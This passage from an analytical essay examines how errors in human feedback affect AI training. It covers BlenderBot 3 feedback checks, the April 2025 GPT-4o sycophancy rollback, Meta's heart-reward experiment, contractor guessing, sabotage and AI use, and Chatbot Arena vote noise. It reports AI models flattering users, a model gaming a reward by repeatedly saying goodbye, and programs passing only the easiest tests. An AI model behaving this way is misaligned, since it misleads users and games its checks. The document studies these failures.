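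Expert relabelling can add the missing information, but only if experts see the right pairs. In the example, an expert who checked 100 randomly chosen unanimous pairs would find about 17 dead-link mistakes, but would find none in 100 of the pairs on which annotators disagreed, which developers may be tempted to send instead. Relabelling the 17 mistaken pairs barely changes the dataset, but finding them can show the developer that links are the problem. The developer can then have every pair with a link relabelled.

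RE-PO could also treat expert labels differently. If the developer fixed an expert's reliability at 0.99, a label that the policy gives a 5% probability would still have an update of 0.79, so the policy could not easily override it. This approach depends on the expert's judgement. The experienced readers in the persuasion experiment accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers even though they could consult the story, so experts need enough time and the means to check facts.

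A script can catch some mistakes without an expert by opening every link in a response, running a program against tests, or recomputing a sum. Its errors don't depend on how persuasive the response sounds. In the arithmetic experiments, even occasional use of a perfect checker helped the runs that had stalled. Partial checks are riskier, as shown by the programs that learned to pass only the two easiest tests.

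## Observations of deployed systems

A company that trains on its users' feedback can't choose how many of the votes are wrong, and it has no answer key to check them against. It can ask other people to judge a sample of the same messages, or train on the votes and watch how the model changes.

### What BlenderBot 3's users clicked

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022 with like and dislike buttons, then had crowd workers check some of the clicks. The workers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. They also judged 31% of users' messages to be poor.

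These figures depend on how Meta combined the workers' answers. Three workers judged each message, and it counted as disliked if any one of them disliked it, so confirming a user's like required all three to agree. If each worker independently disliked a random 20% of messages, at least one of the three would dislike 49% of them, and the check would confirm about half of all dislikes even if users had also clicked at random. The rule can also inflate the 31%, since three workers who each independently disliked only a random 12% of messages would produce about the same figure.

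Xu and colleagues later had workers judge feedback from the chatbot's first three and a half months and used the majority judgment of three workers for each item. The figure for dislikes in the second row is an average over the reasons users gave, weighted by how common each reason was.

| Rule for combining three workers | Likes they agreed with | Dislikes they agreed with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One dislike is enough | 70% | 79% |
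| Majority | 90% | 51% |

Dislikes look more reliable than likes under the first rule, but much less reliable under the second. The two checks used different samples, so the choice of rule may not explain the whole difference. The choice of rule also isn't the main reason so many of the users' own messages seemed poor, because the majority rule gave a similar figure of 34%.

Agreement rates are also a bad guide to how informative a click is. Workers approved of 82.5% of the chatbot's messages that had received no click, 90% of those with a like, and 49% of those with a dislike. Compared with no click, a like roughly halves the odds that a message is poor, and a dislike raises them about fivefold. A developer who threw out the dislikes because half of them seemed wrong would therefore lose the more informative kind of click.

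The workers' judgments aren't an ideal reference either. They agreed with 62% of the dislikes that users had marked "off topic" but only 30% of those marked "other". Users know what they wanted, so they may have had good reasons for a dislike that the three workers couldn't see.

Xu and colleagues then trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot on this data in several ways. They scored its replies with a reward model trained largely on crowd workers' labels, and by how many words they shared with replies written by lab members.

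| Added to the training data | Replies the reward model rated good | Word overlap with the lab's replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original model) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Everything users typed, as text to imitate | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| Users' likes and dislikes | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on users' votes | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Labels from the reward model used for scoring | 90.4% | 17.5 |

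The third and fourth rows start from the same kind of votes. Training directly on the votes helped little, while using them to train a reward model first was useful. One would expect this if many of the users' mistakes were random and averaged out in the reward model. But the reward model could also label messages that nobody had voted on, so the fourth row had far more labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The last row's 90.4% is somewhat circular, since the same reward model supplied both the labels and the score.

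About 31% of BlenderBot 3's users ever clicked a feedback button, and they did so on 4.5% of its messages, which is a high rate for a product. Drawing on two decades of product research, Au (2026) writes in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources* that response rates are often a fraction of a percent, and that the people who respond are mostly either upset or delighted. When his teams asked people why they had given a bad rating, some had misclicked, some had read the scale backwards, and some were angry at a different product. Misclicks should mostly average out with enough votes, but more votes won't correct for the absence of mildly satisfied users.

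### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

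OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. The combined model did well in automatic evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users.

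Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the formal tests before release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

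OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more tentative than its account of what it did and saw. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

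The explanation is plausible. Crowd workers in Anthropic's preference data also favoured responses that agreed with them, and changes that are harmless one at a time could do damage together. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point of the main reward but gains 2 points from users' votes. If the votes make up a share w of the total reward, flattery changes the total by −(1 − w) + 2w, which is positive once w exceeds one third. If w starts at 24% and each of two changes raises it by 6 percentage points, flattery increases the total reward only if both changes are made. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so this example shows only that the explanation is coherent.

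Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, are firmer about the cause. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times and report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They don't say how the teams established this. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test had preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had complained specifically about over-the-top validation, a more pointed warning than the one in OpenAI's post.

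Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI restored. The new reward signal was added only in April, so it can't be the whole cause of the sycophancy. Earlier versions may have used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in some other way, since OpenAI described such feedback as a normal part of training in its first statement.

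The failure of the A/B test is easier to explain than the flattery. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which depend on much the same user judgement that the new reward signal had already trained the model to satisfy. Checking a reward model on held-out labels from the crowd that labelled its training data has the same problem.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The sycophancy tests add a judgement from outside the users' votes, but measuring long-term satisfaction may not, because people also come back to a chatbot that flatters them.

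### What a control group adds

The GPT-4o update shows that a serious bias can get through a large company's checks and reach hundreds of millions of people. It doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data, because several things changed at once and the A/B test compared the whole update with the old model. OpenAI has not reported comparing the update with the same update trained without the thumbs data, which would be needed to isolate their effect.

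Meta has run a randomized experiment on a different feedback signal, the heart reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's responses would get a heart from the user. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this reward, and randomly assigned users to one of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

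| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 1,000 | none | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. The safety score fell too. The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

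The farewells show how a systematic error can arise without any individual user making a mistake. People tend to give a heart at the end of a good conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Each heart may have been sincere, but the reward model still learned that farewells are good, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

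The reward model's average score closely tracked the actual change in hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But the model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. It also penalised justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset it.

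The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so apart from chance, that weight must have caused the differences in behaviour. The increase in hearts at the lower weight is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many. The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o more believable, but it used hearts rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the model agreed with users who were wrong.

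A developer who can't rerun the training can still compare outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced ChatGPT's growing tendency to mention goblins and gremlins. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent there as in other responses. The company then compared training outputs for the same task with and without such words. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

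Holding the task fixed rules out the possibility that some tasks call for goblins. The creature versions may still have been more playful in other ways, but the comparison is much better evidence than the timing of an update. Researchers could test thumbs data the same way, by scoring flattering and plain answers to the same question. The goblins were an easy case because employees and users noticed them. Users don't complain about a bias they enjoy or can't see, so there are no complaints to investigate.

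### Contractors who use AI, guess or sabotage

OpenAI also pays people to judge ChatGPT's answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real users' prompts, summarise what each user wanted, then rate and critique several responses. Part of their work is training the model to be less sycophantic, so their judgements are supposed to correct a bias in users' judgements.

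A week later, the same reporter published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which relies on internal documents and three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for the staffing company Mercor. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as their termination letter. Mercor confirmed that it bans language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

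A fourth anonymous contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they either chose responses at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The article doesn't link this to a particular OpenAI project.

Neither article gives a measured rate for these behaviours, and people who talk to a reporter about misconduct aren't a random sample of contractors. The accounts show that the behaviours occur. How much they matter depends on the kind of error they produce, which can be worked out for a hypothetical crowd.

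Suppose annotators normally pick the better response 80% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter, and 30% of them change their behaviour. The AI judge in the last row is the one from the earlier cleaning example. It is right on 95% of pairs when the better response is longer and 65% when it is shorter.

| What 30% of annotators do | Right labels, better response longer | Right labels, better response shorter | Right labels overall | Length bonus in log-odds |
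| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work normally | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Choose at random | 71% | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| Pick the response they think is worse | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Copy one AI judge | 84.5% | 75.5% | 80% | 0.29 |

Saboteurs reduce accuracy twice as much as people who guess, but in both cases the errors average out with enough labels. Copying an AI is the only behaviour here that adds a bias, but it leaves accuracy unchanged, so a company that tracked only the overall error rate would keep the copiers while firing the guessers.

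The result would be milder if contractors used several chatbots with different habits, though the studies of AI judges found that even models from different companies share many errors. It could be worse if contractors asked the model they were helping to train, since its own preferences would be recorded as human approval. The goblin case shows a related loop, in which text written by one model entered the next model's training data and passed on the habit.

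Random and hostile labels average out only if other people's labels outnumber them on the same kind of item. The fourth contractor doubted that their own choices made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That's reasonable for everyday prompts. But if three contractors share the work on a specialist subject and one of them always picks the worse response, the better response has only a third of the lead it should have, even if the other two never make a mistake.

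The ban on AI use is hard to enforce. According to the internal documents, AI detectors are unreliable, and the reviewers who check other contractors' work are not allowed to use them. Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. These signs can expose a pasted critique, but a contractor who asks a chatbot which response is better and waits a minute before clicking leaves no text to check and doesn't seem suspiciously fast. The ban also covers grammar checkers and translation tools, so some of the contractors caught may have used AI only to polish their comments, which needn't affect their choices.

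### Votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, volunteers type a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry model and had collected about 2 million votes by October 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists the site's safeguards, which include bot detection, a limit on votes from each internet address, and a search for malicious users. These safeguards address bots and cheating more than careless voting.

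Careless votes can move models several places in a ranking. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* tested this by replacing some of 55,000 published votes on 64 models with either random votes or votes for a chosen model. It treated the original votes as the truth.

| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% of votes for this model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
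| Mistral 7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |

The targeted votes moved every model up, while the random votes moved one up, moved one down and left the third where it was, as one would expect from chance. Random votes pull all win rates towards 50%, which shouldn't change the order by itself. But each model had only about 1,700 votes on average, and replacing a tenth of them at random typically shifts its win rate by about half a percentage point. If that is enough to move a model five places, the models in the middle of the table were already almost tied.

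*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change the top rankings. This shows how close the leading models are, but it is little evidence of whether any votes were careless. Nobody has measured how many real Arena votes are careless. The Challenges paper argues that this can't be estimated, partly because careful people disagree so much. It asked four committed computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and organisation, and their agreement beyond chance ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. A filter that removed voters for disagreeing with others would have removed these students too.

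Researchers also use Arena votes to train reward models, where random votes matter less than they do for rankings. Making 10% of the votes random has the same effect as flipping 5% of the labels. The better response keeps 90% of its lead, so training needs only about 1.2 times as many votes to detect a close preference. The same random votes can change the order of models in the middle of a leaderboard.

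A taste that voters share has the opposite effect. If everyone likes confident answers and two models are equally confident, their ranking won't change, but a reward model trained on the votes can learn to reward confidence in any model trained with it. That may have happened in Wen and colleagues' story experiment, which used a reward model based on Arena votes, but the missing story text makes it hard to tell. If researchers had trusted judgements for a set of Arena prompts, they could check directly by applying the earlier length-bonus test to confidence.
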